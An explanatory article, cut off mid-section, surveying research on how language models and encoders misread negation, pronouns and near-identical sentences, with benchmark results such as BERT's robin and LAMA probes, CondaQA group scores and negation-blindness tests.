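# How language models misread negation, pronouns and near-identical texts with different meanings

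## Negation, pronouns and near-identical texts: what the tests measure

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict words. Current models write fluently but still make mistakes when a small part of a sentence carries most of its meaning. For example, a model may answer "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found such errors in all eight models they tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

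A translation program can choose the wrong pronoun when the original text leaves it out. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example from an El País article about a female professor. The article quoted her as saying that she loved knowledge, but used only the verb "dice" ("says"), because Spanish lets a writer omit the pronoun. The program had to work out who was speaking in order to supply one, and it chose "he".

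Programs that compare texts have trouble with nearly identical sentences that differ in meaning. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) points out that such programs rate "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" as close in meaning, though the two contradict each other. One of these programs, MPNet, rated "Global warming is real" as more similar to "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81, where 1 is the maximum) than to "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

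### The linguistic terms

Negation is any expression that denies or reverses all or part of a statement. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) uses a definition from Horn and Wansing that requires only a meaning "in some way opposed" to the original. The wording has to be loose because negation can do more than deny a statement. From "John wasn't famous prior to his TV appearance", for example, a reader also infers that the appearance made him famous. Tan and Blanco collected 214 English negation cues, of which 167 are words with a negative affix, such as "unable" or "careless". The rest are single words like "not", "without" and "forbid", or phrases like "no longer".

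The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to, and English does not always mark it clearly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Everybody didn't leave", which can mean that nobody left, or only that somebody stayed.

Anaphora is the use of an expression, often a pronoun, whose reference depends on an earlier expression, its antecedent. In "Victoria Chen saw her pay jump", the antecedent of "her" is "Victoria Chen". The two expressions corefer because they refer to the same person. Coreference doesn't require a pronoun. If the text later calls Chen "the 38-year-old", that phrase corefers with her name too. Finding the antecedent can take some knowledge of the world. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, discusses a sentence in which Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less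 time to get ready for school". Here "he" refers to Robert, because he woke later, even though Samuel's name is nearer to the pronoun.

Negation can leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to. After "Janet doesn't have a car", for example, a speaker can't continue with "It is a Toyota".

A logical mismatch occurs when two texts share nearly all their words but make different or incompatible claims. A common measure of this overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in both texts together. The two sentences about school share four words out of six, which gives 0.67. "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor" score 1, although they describe different events. *Reasoning with Transformer-based Models* (Helwe, Clavel and Suchanek, 2021) cites this pair as one where BERT, an early and much-studied model, classified the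 first sentence as implying the second.

### How a transformer arrives at a word

Nearly all these models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it learned in training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes them using attention heads and an MLP. Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

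Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head computes weights, adding up to 1, over that token and all the earlier ones. It transforms their vectors, takes the weighted sum and adds the result to the current token's vector. This is how information about "Spain" can reach the question mark at the end of "What is the capital of Spain?".

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the vector at that position and adds its own fixed vector, scaled in proportion to the response. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) relays a comparison to memory lookup, in which the pattern is the key and the added vector is the value stored under it.

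Neither component overwrites anything. Both add to a running total at each position, which researchers call the residual stream. At the last position, leaving aside a rescaling step, the total after L layers is

$$h = E + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (A_i + M_i)$$

where E is the vector that the last token started with, and A_i and M_i are the contributions of the attention heads and the MLP in layer i. The last position has a special role. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so this is the one place where the whole input is available, and it is where the model forms its prediction.

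To predict the next word, the model multiplies h by a large matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities. If the only possible answers were "Madrid", with a logit of 5, and "Paris", with a logit of 3, their probabilities would be 88% and 12%. The model picks its next word from these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

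Because the total is a sum, a model can answer many prompts by adding up separate pieces of evidence. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The Colosseum is in the country of", where "Colosseum" and "country" each independently push towards "Italy" and their effects add up. But "not" can attach to any concept, so on its own it favours no particular answer. The model has to combine it with the words it negates before it can contribute usefully to the sum.

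Models that generate text, including the ones behind chatbots, work from left to right. BERT is a masked model. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, it learned to predict a hidden word in the middle of a text from the words on both sides, so tests of BERT often look like fill-in-the-blank exercises. BERT is also an encoder, a model that turns a text into vectors instead of continuing it. Developers have retrained models of this type to give a whole sentence or document one vector, called its embedding, so that a computer can compare two texts by how closely their embeddings point in the same direction. Many chatbots use encoders to look up documents before they answer, which is one reason Truong and colleagues give for the continued use of such small models. The mistakes these encoders make are similarity scores that are too high, and they can go unnoticed until a search returns the wrong document.

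### Learning words from the company they keep

All these models learn meaning from the contexts in which words occur. In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris hypothesized that similarity in meaning results in similarity of distribution, the contexts in which words appear. J. R. Firth's better-known version is that a word is known by the company it keeps. *Distributional Semantics* (Boleda, 2026) illustrates the idea with "cat" and "dog", which both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet". A program trained only on text can therefore learn that the two words have similar meanings.

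This causes problems for negation. "Not" appears alongside almost every kind of word, so its neighbours reveal little about its meaning. A sentence and its negation also appear in similar contexts. People write about going to school and about not going to school in similar passages, with the same words for teachers and buses. Truong and colleagues blame the distributional hypothesis for the near-identical vectors that such sentences receive and for the poor handling of opposites in general.

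The argument is sound, but it does not show that contexts carry no information about negation. Tan and Blanco trained a very simple classifier on about 6,000 examples to guess, from one sentence alone, whether the next would contain a negation, and it beat chance. In one of their examples, a sentence about a big gate locked from the outside is followed by one in which a woman did not manage to open it. So the contexts of negated and affirmative sentences do differ somewhat. Boleda adds that the approach used to handle single words much better than phrases and sentences, but that newer models have largely overcome this limit. The hypothesis gives a reason to expect weakness, most of all in encoders, but it doesn't rule out that a model could learn negation from text.

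*Language models are not naysayers* (2023) offers a simpler explanation, that models see too little negation because people mostly express themselves in the affirmative. This is hard to reconcile with the counts that Tan and Blanco cite, in which over 28% of sentences in books contain a negation, though only about 9% do in Wikipedia. The kind of negation that tests use may still be rare, since hardly anyone has a reason to write that Paris is not the capital of Spain.

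### Minimal pairs and three ways to score them

A model that answers "Paris" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" may have processed the "not" correctly. It may also answer "Paris" to every question about capitals, or be unable to name Spain's capital. One item can't separate these possibilities, so researchers use minimal pairs, which are two items that differ in one small respect. They can then trace a difference in the output to that change. Yoon and colleagues put each question to a model with and without the negation, and count the negated version only where the model answered the plain one correctly.

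Pronoun tests can follow the same plan. In "The city council denied the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", "they" refers to the council. Changing "feared" to "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators. A model that always picked the subject of the first clause would get the first version right and the second wrong. Such a rule is a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives right answers in common cases and wrong ones in others.

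Shortcuts can earn a good deal of accuracy, the share of single items that a model gets right. Take an imaginary model that answers "no" to everything, and ask it whether a visitor can borrow a book from a certain library on a Sunday, given four versions of a notice:

| Notice | Right answer | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The library is not open on Sundays. | No | No | Right |
| The library is closed on Sundays. | No | No | Right |
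| The library is open on Sundays, but not to visitors. | No | No | Right |
| The library is open on Sundays. | Yes | No | Wrong |

Suppose every group in a test has three items with the answer "no" and one with the answer "yes". A model that always answers "no" will have an accuracy of 75%, but its group consistency, the share of groups in which every item is right, will be zero. Both scores will stay the same however long the test is.

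Real results can be nearly as lopsided. Tan and Blanco cite scores for BERT-large on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages whose negations people had edited. The model scored 46.3% on items but 2.2% on groups, partly because a group counts only if all four answers are right. If BERT's errors had fallen at random, 46.3% on items would have meant about 4.6% on groups. The actual group score is even lower, as one would expect if the model tended to repeat the same answer when the passage changed.

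This kind of inconsistency also occurs without negation. Porada gives the example of a system that rates "a person breathing" as highly plausible but not "a dentist breathing".

Consistency is a strict measure and can hide partial success. Sensitivity is more lenient. It is the share of pairs in which adding the negation moves the model's preference in the right direction, even if the answer stays the same. In the earlier example, the logits were 5 for "Madrid" and 3 for "Paris". If "not" lowers the logit for "Madrid" to 4.1 and leaves "Paris" unchanged, the probability of "Madrid" falls from 88% to 75%. The model still answers "Madrid", so the item counts as a failure for accuracy but a success for sensitivity.

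Zhou and colleagues found this gap in six open models. Given a negated prompt and two candidate answers, the models preferred the right one only 45 to 58% of the time, which is about chance level. But their preferences shifted in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, so the "not" did have some internal effect. It is debatable how much this counts in the models' favor, because the sensitivity measure counts a tiny shift as much as a large one, and a model could score 100% on it without ever changing its answer.

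## Filling in the blank after "not": BERT in 2020 and the dispute over larger models

Two tests of BERT provided the first widely cited evidence that language models ignore "not". Both appeared as preprints in 2019 and in print in 2020. They had BERT fill in blanks in sentences, which it was already trained to do, so the researchers didn't need to train it on a new task first.

### Robins, birds and trees

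In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger (2019) used sentences from a 1983 psychology experiment by Fischler and colleagues. They had measured the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a word, which reflects how well the word fits what came before. "Bird" fitted better than "tree" after "A robin is a", but also after "A robin is not a", where it makes the sentence false. People's quickest reaction had missed the negation, and Ettinger tested whether BERT would miss it too.

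The test had 72 sentences, which paired each of 18 nouns with a right category and a wrong one, with and without "not". Ettinger tried two sizes of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Both models gave the true word a higher probability than the false one in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negated ones.

BERT's five most likely words included the right category for every affirmative sentence, so a failure to learn the categories can't explain its errors on negated ones. After "A robin is not a", the larger BERT's five most likely words were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

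Ettinger added 16 sentence frames from a 2008 study that compared natural sentences with less natural ones. In natural negated sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", the larger BERT preferred the true word every time and the smaller one did so in 87.5% of cases. In the less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad", both scored zero again. Each percentage is based on only about eight sentences. Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself made the difference and suspects that BERT had seen more statements like the natural ones in training. That would also explain why its top two words for the affirmative version of the smokers sentence were "difficult" and "easy".

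### Negating 42,867 facts

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, worked on a much larger scale than eighteen nouns. They started from LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts that Petroni and colleagues had built to test models' factual recall. Most of its sentences come from templates, such as "X was born in Y". Kassner and Schütze inserted a negation into each template by hand, which gave them 42,867 negated sentences. They tested both sizes of BERT and three other models.

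They counted how often a model's first answer stayed the same when a statement was negated, on the assumption that a statement and its denial should not share an answer. They could not score accuracy because "The theory of relativity was not developed by ..." has millions of right answers. On the largest group, 20,006 facts from Wikidata, the first answer stayed the same in 45% of cases for the larger BERT and 52% for the smaller. It stayed the same in 89% of cases for one version of ELMo, an older model.

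Kassner and Schütze also compared the full ranked lists of answers for a statement and its denial. The two lists were usually very similar, with a correlation above 0.85. A reviewer wondered whether any two questions about birthplaces would produce similar lists, so they compared "Einstein was born in ..." with "Newton was born in ...". In most groups of facts, changing the person altered the larger BERT's list more than adding "not" did.

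In the best-known example, the larger BERT completed "Birds can ..." with "fly" at a probability of about 61%. It also completed "Birds cannot ..." with "fly", at about 74%. The model also gave some sensible answers. Its first answer for "Lexus is owned by ..." was "Toyota", but it completed "Lexus is not owned by ..." with "Ferrari".

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT had seen too few negated sentences. They therefore trained a new BERT on an artificial collection with equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, all of the form "x is good" or "x is not bad". The 200 subjects fell into groups with shared properties, so the model could in principle work out a missing sentence from the others. It was about 90% accurate on sentences from its training but only 20% accurate on new ones. When they trained it to label sentences as true or false, it labeled every new one correctly.

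They concluded that BERT can learn negation from labelled examples but not from raw text. However, the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy on new affirmative sentences was also 20%, so this BERT generalised badly with or without "not".

### Who would say that birds cannot fly?

Both tests treat a false completion as a mistake. In *Context Matters*, Gubelmann and Handschuh (2022) objected that BERT learned to predict what people write, and people sometimes write that birds cannot fly, perhaps because they are looking at an ostrich or being sarcastic about someone else's silly claim. Hardly anyone writes that birds cannot breastfeed, although it's true. A human reader of the test imagines something like a biology lesson, where only true statements are acceptable, but the test gives the model no indication of that setting.

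Gubelmann and Handschuh added the missing context to the test. A typical item reads "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ...". Any verb except "draw" is acceptable. To make this difficult, they first had each model complete "Jessica is a printer and she likes to ..." and then used the model's most likely word as the one that Jessica dislikes. In other versions, they used a word that the model ranked lower. They generated about 12 million sentences from 43 templates, 200 first names and 91 professions.

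They also used a version without negation, in which Jessica "tries to draw as often as possible" and "draw" is a fine answer. A model that ignored "not" would repeat the verb about as often in both versions. The best model, RoBERTa-large (a successor of BERT) with further training on sentences from Wikipedia, repeated the verb in 52% of the affirmative items but only 8% of the negated ones. When the second sentence was about somebody else, as in "Unlike him, Cleopatra does like to ...", the RoBERTa models repeated the verb about 86% of the time, so they had not just learned to avoid any verb that follows "doesn't like to".

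So "not" does affect these models, and the claim that they ignore it is too strong. But the new test is easier in one respect, because the excluded word appears in the text right after "doesn't like to", whereas "A robin is not a ..." requires the model to recall the category and then reject it. The results for the larger BERT fit this reading. Even after further training, it repeated the excluded verb in almost 40% of cases when that verb was its first choice, against about 2% when the verb was further down its list. "Fly" is BERT's first choice for what birds can do, so the 40% figure is the closer parallel. It's also hard to think of a context that would justify "A robin is not a robin", the larger BERT's first answer in Ettinger's test.

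Distance mattered too. When Gubelmann and Handschuh inserted a sentence about its being a sunny Tuesday, the best model's error rate rose to 30%.

### Training data in which "not" hardly matters

Developers usually trained BERT further for a particular task. A common one was natural language inference (NLI), which means judging whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) found that the standard NLI benchmarks contained few negations, and that a model could often ignore those few and still judge correctly. Suppose the premise is "A man who is not wearing a hat plays the guitar" and the hypothesis is "A man plays music". The premise entails the hypothesis whether or not the man is wearing a hat, so a model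 that ignores the "not" can still give the right answer.

Later counts gave similar results. Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, found common negation words in 4.3% of the hypotheses in SNLI, which uses image captions as premises, and in 1.9% of those in FEVER, which uses text from Wikipedia.

Where negations did occur, they often marked a contradiction, which gave models a different shortcut. *Understanding by Understanding Not* (Hosseini, Hjelm and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which models tended to label sentence pairs containing "no" or "not" as contradictions even when they weren't.

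*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes a test that Hossain and colleagues built, in which these shortcuts fail. They took 500 pairs from each of three NLI collections and negated the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis, or both. People then labelled the 4,500 new pairs. Hosseini and colleagues report that a BERT trained on SNLI scored 89% on the ordinary test and 44% on the negated pairs, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%. On MNLI, a more varied collection, the score fell from 83% to 61%.

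Natural language inference (NLI) data can't be why BERT put "bird" after "A robin is not a", because Ettinger tested the model before it was trained on any. But the data do explain how a model could score close to 90% on a language-understanding test without handling negation, and why its developers might not have noticed.

### Do larger models do better?

BERT was small by later standards, and researchers disagree about whether size helps. *Language models are not naysayers* tested models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. One of its tests has 3,360 sentences such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of ...", each with a list of wrong words, in this case "NSAID", "painkiller", "drug" and "medicine". The score, called the weighted hit rate, is

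$$\mathrm{WHR}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i \, \mathbb{1}(w_i \in W)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i}$$

where w_i is the model's i-th likeliest word, c_i is its probability, W is the list of wrong words, and the indicator is 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if not. In other words, it takes the model's top k words and measures how much of their combined probability belongs to wrong ones. Lower is better.

Larger models did worse, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. In the GPT-Neo family, the smallest model had the best score. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 0.083 (higher is worse), and GPT-3, with 175 billion, scored 0.172. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, did worse still, at 0.195. The GPT-Neo models also did worse when the prompt stated the relevant fact first. When "Ibuprofen is a type of medicine" came before the negated sentence,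 they tended to copy "medicine" from the first sentence.

On NLI, by contrast, size had almost no effect on the GPT-Neo models, which mostly scored at or below chance, but training to follow instructions helped a great deal. On the negated SNLI pairs, GPT-3 got 27% right and InstructGPT 64%. But InstructGPT scored 47%, slightly below chance, on pairs such as "The man does not own a dog" and "The man does not own a mammal", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second because he may own a cat.

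Neither trend is clear evidence about negation. A model has to have learned that ibuprofen is a drug before it can wrongly deny it, so a small model may avoid the mistake only because it hasn't learned that fact. Yoon and colleagues' scoring method guards against this, but the weighted hit rate does not. *Language models are not naysayers* acknowledges that models without instruction training do little better than chance on NLI even when there is no negation. Their flat trend therefore shows that they can't do the task, but not whether negation contributes to the failure.

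Vrabcová and colleagues took more care over this, giving each premise two hypotheses that differ only in the negation of the main verb, such as "There is someone jumping" and "There isn't anyone jumping". They left out pairs where the premise doesn't determine whether the hypothesis is true, so exactly one of the two hypotheses is true. The English data contain 2,600 such sets from FEVER and 6,261 from SNLI. A program added or removed the negations, and the researchers checked all its sentences by hand. They then used DeepL to translate the data into Czech, German and Ukrainian and checked samples of the result. DeepL mistranslated "isn't eating pb and j" into Ukrainian as "isn't eating ice cream with soy beans".

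| | *Language models are not naysayers* | Vrabcová and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly without instruction training, 125 million to 175 billion parameters | Nine models with instruction training, 1.5 to 123 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Filling blanks, synonyms and antonyms, NLI | True-or-false version of NLI |
| Comparison with the same item without negation | No | Yes |
| Languages | English | English, Czech, German, Ukrainian |
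| Larger models | Worse at filling blanks, no better at NLI | Mostly better |

Vrabcová and colleagues measured how often a model gave opposite answers to the two hypotheses. They call this sensitivity, but it is stricter than Zhou and colleagues' measure of the same name, because the answer itself has to change. Across the eight combinations of language and collection, sensitivity ranged from 49% to 81% for the Llama model with 3 billion parameters and from 79% to 95% for the one with 70 billion. Size helped a lot on FEVER, whose premises are long and specific, but rather little on SNLI. The middle-sized Mistral model did worse than the smallest on several sets. The differences between languages were not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes robustness to negation as language-dependent.

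The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. All nine models in the 2025 study had instruction training, which the 2023 study had already found helps with NLI. The later study adds that larger models usually do better among those with such training. It did not repeat the fill-in-the-blank test, where instruction training had made the results worse. *Language models are not naysayers* also mentions a small trial in which ChatGPT did well on difficult items, and warns that its main findings may not hold for newer models.

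### Words that need a negation

Larger models also handle the grammar of negation better. English speakers can say "She does not drink milk anymore", but "She drinks milk anymore" sounds wrong to most of them. Linguists call words such as "anymore" and "ever" negative polarity items, because they normally need a negation or a similar context, such as a question. In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) collected 12,866 such pairs in 33 languages, most of them made by changing sentences from real texts. They counted how often a model gave the grammatical version a higher probability.

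Güven and colleagues ran the same test on a 5-gram model, a simple program that predicts a word from the previous four using counts of word sequences in a body of text. It got 63% of the pairs right. The twelve multilingual language models averaged 94.5% on the pairs it got right and 87.7% on those it got wrong. Whether the 5-gram model succeeded predicted their errors better than any other property the researchers examined, including the type of language and the distance between the polarity item and its negation. The gap in accuracy between the two sets of pairs shrank with model size, from 13.1 points for a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to 2.8 for one with 27 billion.

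Small models may rely on short word sequences, but this is uncertain because the pairs that a 5-gram model gets wrong also tend to have more words between "not" and "anymore", and longer distances lowered every model's accuracy. In English, all twelve models scored above 98% while the 5-gram model scored only 62%, so they must use more than short sequences there. A model could score well on this test and still make BERT's mistake about the robin, because it can learn that "anymore" goes with "not" without learning that "not" makes a true sentence false.

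### Penalising the wrong word

Hosseini and colleagues tried to teach BERT this effect on truth directly. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the word that belongs in the blank. They added unlikelihood training, which penalises it for giving a high probability to a word that doesn't belong there. The penalty, or loss, is

$$L_{UL}(x_u) = -\log\left(1 - p(x_u \mid x_{1:T})\right)$$

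where x_u is the unwanted word and p is the probability that the model gives it after reading the whole input, x_1 to x_T. If that probability is 0.9, the loss is 2.3. At 0.1 it is only about 0.1, so training pushes the probability down.

The unwanted words came from Wikipedia. A program turned a sentence such as "Humans have a rational soul" into "Humans do not have a rational soul" and blanked out "soul". But a negated sentence isn't always false. "He did not advocate improvements" may well be true, depending on who "he" is. Hosseini and colleagues therefore put the original sentence before the negated one, so that filling the blank with "soul" would contradict what the model had just read. Without this reference sentence, the method did not change the results on the Wikidata facts.

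This kind of training can also damage what a model already knows. To prevent that, the researchers mixed in examples where the second sentence repeats the first without "not", and penalised BERT for any departure from its original predictions. This second penalty is a form of knowledge distillation.

They tested the result on negated LAMA. An error here means that the model's first answer to the negated sentence is the word that is right for the plain one. All figures are percentages for the smaller BERT:

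| Source of the facts | Plain sentences right, before | Errors after "not", before | Errors, distillation only | Errors, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 13.5 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| ConceptNet | 15.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| T-REx (Wikidata) | 29.1 | 21.4 | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Google-RE | 10.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 1.1 |

The average error fell from 9% to 4%, and accuracy on the plain sentences barely changed. BERT had previously completed "iOS is not developed by ..." with "Apple", but now chose "Microsoft". The test sentences came without a reference sentence, so BERT had learned to do more than avoid a word it had just seen.

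The error rates look low even before training, mostly because BERT couldn't complete many of the plain sentences correctly. On T-REx it got 29.1% of the plain sentences right and wrongly gave the same answer in 21.4% of the negated ones. If these were largely the same facts, it repeated about three quarters of its correct answers in the negated sentences before training and about two fifths afterwards. On SQuAD and ConceptNet, part of the improvement came from distillation alone, which uses no negated sentences.

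The benefits did not carry over well to other tasks or to a larger model. On Hossain and colleagues' negated pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 74% for RTE, the smallest of the three collections, but by less than two points for SNLI and MNLI. Hosseini and colleagues suspect that the long training on those two erased what BERT had learned about "not". Training the larger BERT at the same learning rate (how far each step changes the model) slightly increased its errors on negated LAMA. A learning rate ten times higher reduced errors on negated T-REx from 23.0% to 20.9%, but also lowered the share of plain sentences the model got right from 30.8% to 28.4%.

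## Reading passages whose negation has been edited

Fill-in-the-blank tests show whether "not" changes a model's next word, but a reader also has to work out what follows from a negation. For example, a reader can infer from "The ferry does not carry cars" that a family will have to leave its car on the mainland. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) tested this kind of inference with 14,182 question-and-answer pairs about Wikipedia passages.

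### One passage, four versions

Each annotator chose a passage containing a negation and rewrote it in three ways: a paraphrase that kept the meaning, a scope edit that changed which part of the sentence the negation applied to, and an affirmative edit that removed the negation. The annotator also wrote at least three questions about what the original negation implied, and answered each one for the original and all three rewrites.

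Here is an invented example, in which the ferry is the only way to reach an island:

| Version | Sentence | Could a cyclist tour the island on her own bicycle? | Would a family have to leave its car behind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The ferry does not carry cars or bicycles. | No | Yes |
| Paraphrase | The ferry takes neither cars nor bicycles. | No | Yes |
| Scope edit | The ferry does not carry cars, but it does carry bicycles. | Yes | Yes |
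| Affirmative edit | The ferry carries cars and bicycles. | Yes | No |

The paraphrase should not change either answer, while the scope edit changes only the answer about the bicycle. In CondaQA, scope edits changed 70.6% of the answers and affirmative edits changed 77.7%.

The real questions are harder than these. They average 24 words and often require some knowledge of people. One passage explains that Benjamin Disraeli's father came from a family "of no great distinction" and that Disraeli, who disliked the commonplace, invented a grander family. The question is whether he would have been flattered by a biography that explored his middle-class upbringing.

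Five people answered each test question, and Ravichander and colleagues kept it only if at least four agreed, except for some questions with the answer "don't know", which they checked themselves. To look for shortcuts, they also tested a model on the questions without the passages. It got 52% right, little better than the 48% it would have got by always answering "No".

### Scores on items and on groups

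A group in CondaQA is one question with all four versions of its passage. These are some of the scores from 2022, in percent:

| | Training on CondaQA | Items right | Groups right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 91.9 | 81.6 |
| UnifiedQA-v2, 3 billion parameters | Full | 73.3 | 42.2 |
| UnifiedQA-v2, 11 billion parameters | None | 73.1 | 40.0 |
| InstructGPT, reasoning step by step | A few examples in the prompt | 66.3 | 27.3 |
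| InstructGPT | A few examples in the prompt | 60.9 | 20.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | Full | 54.1 | 13.6 |
| Always "No" | | 47.8 | 1.4 |
| BERT-large | Full | 46.3 | 2.2 |

BERT-large did slightly worse than a program that always answers "No", even after training on thousands of these questions. The best model, UnifiedQA-v2, had already been trained on 20 other collections of questions.

Much of the drop from 73% of items to 42% of groups would be expected from any errors, since random ones would have left only about 29% of groups right. The breakdown by type of edit is better evidence of a problem with negation. Ravichander and colleagues took the questions that the best model had answered correctly for the original passage. The model was right again 91% of the time when a scope edit left the answer unchanged, but only 63% of the time when the edit changed the answer. In 1,080 pairs where removing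 the negation should have changed the answer, the model changed its answer 44% of the time. So it did respond to negation, but it kept its old answer too often.

Tan and Blanco published newer scores in 2026, but only for small models. Without training on CondaQA, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters got 58.9% of items and 14.8% of groups right. UnifiedQA-v2 of the same size, also untrained on CondaQA, got 69.4% and 34.9% in 2022, so its training on other questions probably mattered more than its age. These results are a poor guide to the leading models of 2026, which are far larger.

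### Separating a missed negation from a missed fact

A wrong answer on CondaQA may have nothing to do with negation. A model could get the Disraeli question wrong because it misjudges how a vain man would react to a biography. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, used simpler questions, each in a plain and a negated version. One passage describes how Jimi Hendrix set his guitar on fire at a festival in 1967. Mistral-7B answered "Jimi Hendrix" both when asked who set fire to his guitar there and when asked who did not. The model had clearly found who set the fire, so a failure to find that fact can't explain its second answer.

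Kim and colleagues call this negation blindness. Their score is the number of questions where a model gets the plain version right and then repeats that answer for the negated version, divided by the number of all questions. This flatters a weak model, because a question it can't answer in the first place can never count against it. Dividing by the number of plain questions the model got right removes that advantage. The last column of this table does so for the yes-or-no questions (all figures in percent):

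| Model | Plain questions right | Repeats, out of all questions | Repeats, out of plain questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 75.8 | 30.9 | 40.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 31.7 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 84.6 | 38.5 | 45.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90.2 | 49.7 | 55.1 |

Kim and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had the least negation blindness on these questions, but the corrected figures show that Mistral did. Because the right answer to every plain question was "yes", a model that answers "yes" too readily would also appear blind to negation.

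Multiple choice gives clearer evidence. When a model is asked who did not set fire to his guitar and is given four names, three are correct, so guessing would give 75% accuracy. Llama 3.1 scored 31% and Mistral 33%, so they usually picked the only wrong name. However, Mistral repeated its answer much less often when it could answer in its own words (28%) than on multiple-choice questions (67%).

Repeats were also more common when the answer was a well-known person or thing, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Llama 3.1's repeat rate was 31 points higher for the most popular quarter of answers than for the least popular quarter. Every passage contained the relevant fact, so fame should not have mattered to a careful reader. The model may associate a famous name with the question so strongly that it gives that name despite the "not".

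Larger models repeated themselves less. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model scored 37 points lower on multiple choice than the 8-billion-parameter one. Telling models to reason step by step lowered the average score of all four but raised ChatGPT's score on yes-or-no questions from 30.9% to 35.4%. Training Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 examples of long reasoning worked much better. The model then repeated itself on 17.4% of open questions, down from 46.9%, and its accuracy on plain questions fell by less than three points.

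Many current models reason before they answer, so they would probably do much better on CondaQA than the models of 2022. But Yoon and colleagues still found repeated answers in models from 2026.

### Choosing the exact negation

In most of Kim and colleagues' questions, "not" simply applies to the main verb. In a longer sentence, a reader also has to see which part the negation covers. So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, tested this with 1,261 sentences, each with four options from which the model had to pick the correct negation. For the invented sentence "The bridge that the army built is in Porto", the options might be:

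| Option | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard negation (correct) | Reverses the truth of the whole sentence | The bridge that the army built is not in Porto. |
| Local negation | Negates only a part, such as a subordinate clause | The bridge that the army did not build is in Porto. |
| Contradiction | Can't be true together with the original, but has no explicit negation | The bridge that the army built is in Lyon. |
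| Paraphrase | Keeps the meaning but changes the wording | Porto has the bridge that the army constructed. |

The contradiction is wrong because it is not the exact opposite of the original. If the bridge is in Turin, both sentences are false.

So and colleagues wrote the standard and local negations by hand, because language models often produced a local negation when asked for a standard one. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters made the same mistake when choosing between answers. In one version of the test, it got 54% of the items wrong without examples, compared with 75% for random guessing. Local negations made up 74% of its wrong choices and paraphrases only 2%. The model seems to have detected that the answer should contain a negation, but not where the negation belonged. Training on 3,772 sentences and their negations cut the error rate to 23%, and 87% of the remaining errors were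 local negations.

Sentences with two main clauses were the hardest for the model. The exact negation of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" is that he failed to do at least one of the two. The local negation is "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting". The model chose the local negation for 58.5% of these sentences, compared with only 25% of sentences with a relative clause, like the one about the bridge.

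These errors are less serious than they look. If he skipped the meeting, the original sentence is false, and many speakers would accept the local negation as a denial of it. Choosing the exact negation requires a rule of formal logic as well as an understanding of "not". So and colleagues also tested people, who did well on average, though not all of them found the distinctions easy.

### Two negations that cancel

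In *It is not True that Transformers are Inductive Learners*, Sullivan (2024) tested a different rule of logic, that two negations cancel out. He used six models already trained for natural language inference (NLI) on datasets such as SNLI and MNLI, where negation is rare. He added "it is not true that" one to several times before the second sentence of each pair. An odd number of these prefixes swaps entailment and contradiction, while an even number leaves the label unchanged. Pairs in which the first sentence neither entails nor contradicts the second keep their label in both cases.

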